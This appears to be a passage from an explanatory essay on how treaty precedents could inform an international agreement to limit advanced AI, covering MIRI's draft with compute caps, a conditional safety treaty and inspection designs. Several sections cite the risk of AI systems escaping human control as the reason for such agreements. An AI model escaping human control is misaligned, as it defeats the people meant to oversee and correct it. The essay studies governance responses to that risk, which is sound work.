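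In December 2016 the UN General Assembly called a conference to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons and allowed it to decide by a two-thirds vote. After about four weeks of formal talks, the conference adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so no participant had nuclear weapons to give up, which made agreement much easier. The treaty then took another 42 months to enter into force.

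### Orders from the Security Council

Binding Security Council resolutions need no ratification. The Council unanimously passed resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on the United States. It required all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge.

Much of the resolution's content came from a 1999 convention on terrorist financing, which only four states had ratified in the 21 months before the attacks. The Council made these rules binding on all states 17 days after the attacks. But the resolution did not define terrorism, and some governments used it to justify harsh laws against their opponents.

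The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, seven months after President George W. Bush proposed it. The resolution requires every state to stop terrorists, smugglers and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Several governments complained that the Council was making laws for the whole world. Pakistan, then a Council member, objected that five nuclear-armed states with vetoes should not be in charge of preventing others from getting such weapons, but it voted for the resolution.

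Neither resolution required the permanent members to give up anything they valued, since none of them wanted to arm terrorists. A similar resolution on AI could order every government to stop private companies from training dangerous systems, but it would be much harder to pass because the United States and China want their AI companies to succeed.

### Did the main producers change their conduct?

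Supporters of the landmine treaty argue that it stigmatised the weapon even in countries that never joined. Global Rift says the main holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines for years. The United States has used almost none since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 President Obama adopted most of the treaty's rules everywhere except the Korean Peninsula. But the United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, four years before the Ottawa conference, so the treaty cannot have been the only reason for its restraint.

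That restraint was also easy to reverse. Trump loosened the policy in 2020, and Biden tightened it in 2022 but then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. The United States reversed the policy again in December 2025. Landmine Monitor (2025) still lists 12 countries outside the treaty as producers, including China, India and Russia, although only four appeared to be actively producing. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

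The treaty changed its own members much more. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. But five members have now left, which the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five blamed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

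A member can leave the treaty on six months' notice, unless it is at war when the notice runs out. Ukraine is at war, so it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty instead. The UN and Canada say the treaty does not allow this. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

The record on cluster munitions is similar. The last American manufacturer announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because of political pressure, but the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from its stocks in 2023. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions too, in March 2025. The mine-clearance charity MAG (2026) lists nine countries where new use in 2025 and 2026 is believed or suspected to have left unexploded bombs.

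The nuclear ban seems to have had the least effect on the countries it was aimed at. Yusupov (2026) reports in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that nuclear-armed states are still resisting disarmament commitments and spending more on their arsenals.

Stigma has worked best on weapons that armies could manage without. The stigma against landmines weakened once they looked useful against a Russian invasion, and no country has given up nuclear weapons because of stigma. Governments that see advanced AI as essential to their economy and security will probably treat it more like nuclear weapons. Oliver Guest also doubted that social pressure would change the policies of powerful countries much, though campaigners for the nuclear ban disagree.

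### Why start with the United States and China?

An AI treaty that copied the Ottawa method could include more than 100 countries and still leave most of the world's AI computing power unregulated. Several proposals therefore begin with the two countries that matter most, the United States and China.

Guest chose the United States and China because dangerous training runs seemed especially likely there, and because their rivalry makes a race more likely. If both countries wanted an agreement, they could make one without a UN forum.

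Guest still preferred that the United States settle terms with its allies first, because China would probably not accept limits that left out countries such as the UK, which could plausibly build advanced AI. The allies would need only an informal understanding, which is quicker to reach than a treaty, and Chinese leaders might find it less humiliating than an invitation to join a finished Western agreement. But if the allies were hard to coordinate, Guest thought direct talks between the two powers would be better.

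### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, has published the most detailed plan of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement with commentary.

A council with two initial members, the United States and China, would run the agreement. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could admit more members. Until it did, the other countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them, and any amendment the United States and China agreed on would take effect for everyone.

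The duties apply from the start and depend mainly on computing power:

- The parties ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Some models released in 2025 already exceeded this.
- Developers need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.
- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

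The third rule makes the first two harder to break in secret. An H100 performs at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the largest unmonitored cluster would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or two years of non-stop work at full speed, to reach the ban. It could reach the lower limit in about a week.

The council would decide by consensus, which is far simpler with two members than with 193, but each would still have a veto. The head of the agreement's technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Surprise inspections of suspected sites would also need consensus, so either government could block one on its own territory. But each would receive everything the technical body learned and could keep using its own satellites and spies.

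A related MIRI text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, proposes a 15-seat council instead. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats, and the other parties would elect the remaining ten. A majority could order an inspection, and the council would vote on a change to the technical limits if it did not reach consensus within 24 hours. A powerful country would find it harder to obstruct this council, which would probably make it harder to get the United States and China to sign.

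Both drafts rely on strong pressure to bring in other countries. Members could use monitored AI chips and sell them to one another, but would deny them to countries outside. Members could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Such threats might work on a middle power, but it is hard to imagine anyone enforcing them against the United States or China.

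Other countries would need to join fairly soon. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The landmine treaty took 18 months from adoption to entry into force, so two years might be enough to sign up willing countries, but not necessarily reluctant ones.

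Waiting also makes enforcement harder. On past trends, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so after two years a holdout would need only a ninth as much. The draft would ban some AI research to slow this trend, but the ban would be difficult to check because a few researchers with ordinary computers can do some of this research.

Taiwan is a particular problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, under which Taiwan admits international inspectors without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

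They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this, and outline a slower path. The two powers would begin with a joint declaration, then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their riskiest systems and announce large training runs in advance. Binding limits would come later. The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps.

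### The conditional AI safety treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, another nonprofit, hopes countries will sign an agreement sooner if they don't have to give anything up right away. In TIME in November 2024, it proposed that countries, including at least the United States and China, agree in advance to halt unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government-run AI safety institutes would decide when that point had been reached. A developer could continue if it showed that the risk of losing control was below a set level, such as 0.002% a year, which the proposal gives as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors.

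*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turns this into a fuller design. A training run above a set amount of computing power would trigger close oversight. The institutes would test the model during development, and if they found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make the company pause. The design does not specify the amount of computing power. In the earlier proposals it reviews, regulation starts at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

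A government might sign this treaty more readily than MIRI's because most of its burdens would come later, if at all. But the signatories would have to trust each other's institutes. Scholefield and colleagues expect that, for security reasons, an institute may be able to examine only models built in its own country. American officials would then decide whether an American company had to stop, and China would have to rely on their judgment. China also had no single official institute when the design was published, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

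Another weakness is that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, according to Britain's institute. Scher and colleagues object to waiting for a warning sign because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once a company has trained a system with such an ability, governments must control how people use it as well as how others train new ones, which requires more intrusive checks.

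Scholefield and colleagues favour using trade and a share of AI's benefits to bring in other countries. In one scheme they discuss, an international body would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China took part, few governments could ignore it. The first powers to sign would also have a selfish reason to police everyone else, since an uncontrollable system built elsewhere would threaten them too.

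### Who would inspect whom?

A two-country agreement could probably begin inspections with the countries' own staff, while an agreement among many countries would be more likely to need an international agency. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties made between 1959 and 2015. The parties inspected each other in 95% of the bilateral cases. International institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of the multilateral cases, compared with 4.9% of the bilateral ones.

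Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. If every pair of countries needed its own arrangement like this, n countries would need n(n − 1)/2 of them, which is one for two countries, 45 for ten and 18,528 for all 193 UN members. An agency avoids the need for separate arrangements between each pair, and a government finds it harder to dismiss a neutral inspector's findings as a rival's propaganda.

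Still, more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use an institution's inspectors, so a large membership does not always require an agency. An AI agreement may need fewer pairs than the formula gives, because only a few countries have data centres worth inspecting.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new agency for a multilateral AI treaty. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They want unusual computing activity to trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have avoided accusing countries with powerful allies.

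They also point out that the comparison with weapons partly fails because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector has to judge what a system can do. People qualified to do that can earn $500,000 to $3 million a year at an AI company, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 as an international inspector.

The two-country route therefore has a practical advantage at the start, because the United States and China could each send people to the other's data centres without first building an agency. They could then hand over some of the work as more countries joined.

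### Would other countries accept the rules?

Rules written by two powers may look like an attempt to keep other countries behind. Pakistan warned at the UN in September 2026 that slowing AI must not become "gatekeeping", and a two-power agreement might draw the same objection. Countries that had no say might smuggle chips or host companies that wanted to escape the rules.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best precedent for overcoming this objection. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, and other governments then won stronger promises on civilian nuclear technology and disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the result ten months later. The treaty openly gives five countries a privileged status, yet 191 countries have joined. But India called it discriminatory, refused to join and built nuclear weapons, and Israel and Pakistan also built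 them outside the treaty. Such gaps could be more dangerous in an AI agreement if a single superintelligent system were enough to cause a catastrophe.

The two powers could gain wider support in the same order, by first agreeing on a core text and then letting other countries bargain over what they would receive for joining. The Security Council could also extend the agreement to every country. The Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran six days after the eight parties concluded it. Extending an AI agreement this way would be quick, but it would need the consent of Britain, France and Russia, and it would probably revive the complaints about resolution 1540.

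A small group must still get its own members to agree, and the United States currently rejects international rules on AI. Moving the talks to a smaller group would prevent Russia from blocking the agenda and make it easier to trade concessions in private, but would not give either power a reason to accept limits.

The nuclear test ban shows how long a small group can be stuck. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in October 1958. Early in 1963 they were still arguing about inspections, with the Americans asking for seven a year and the Soviets offering three. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides. That July they left underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for inspectors, and finished the treaty in less than two weeks. The treaty entered into force in October. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere,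 France until 1974 and China until 1980.
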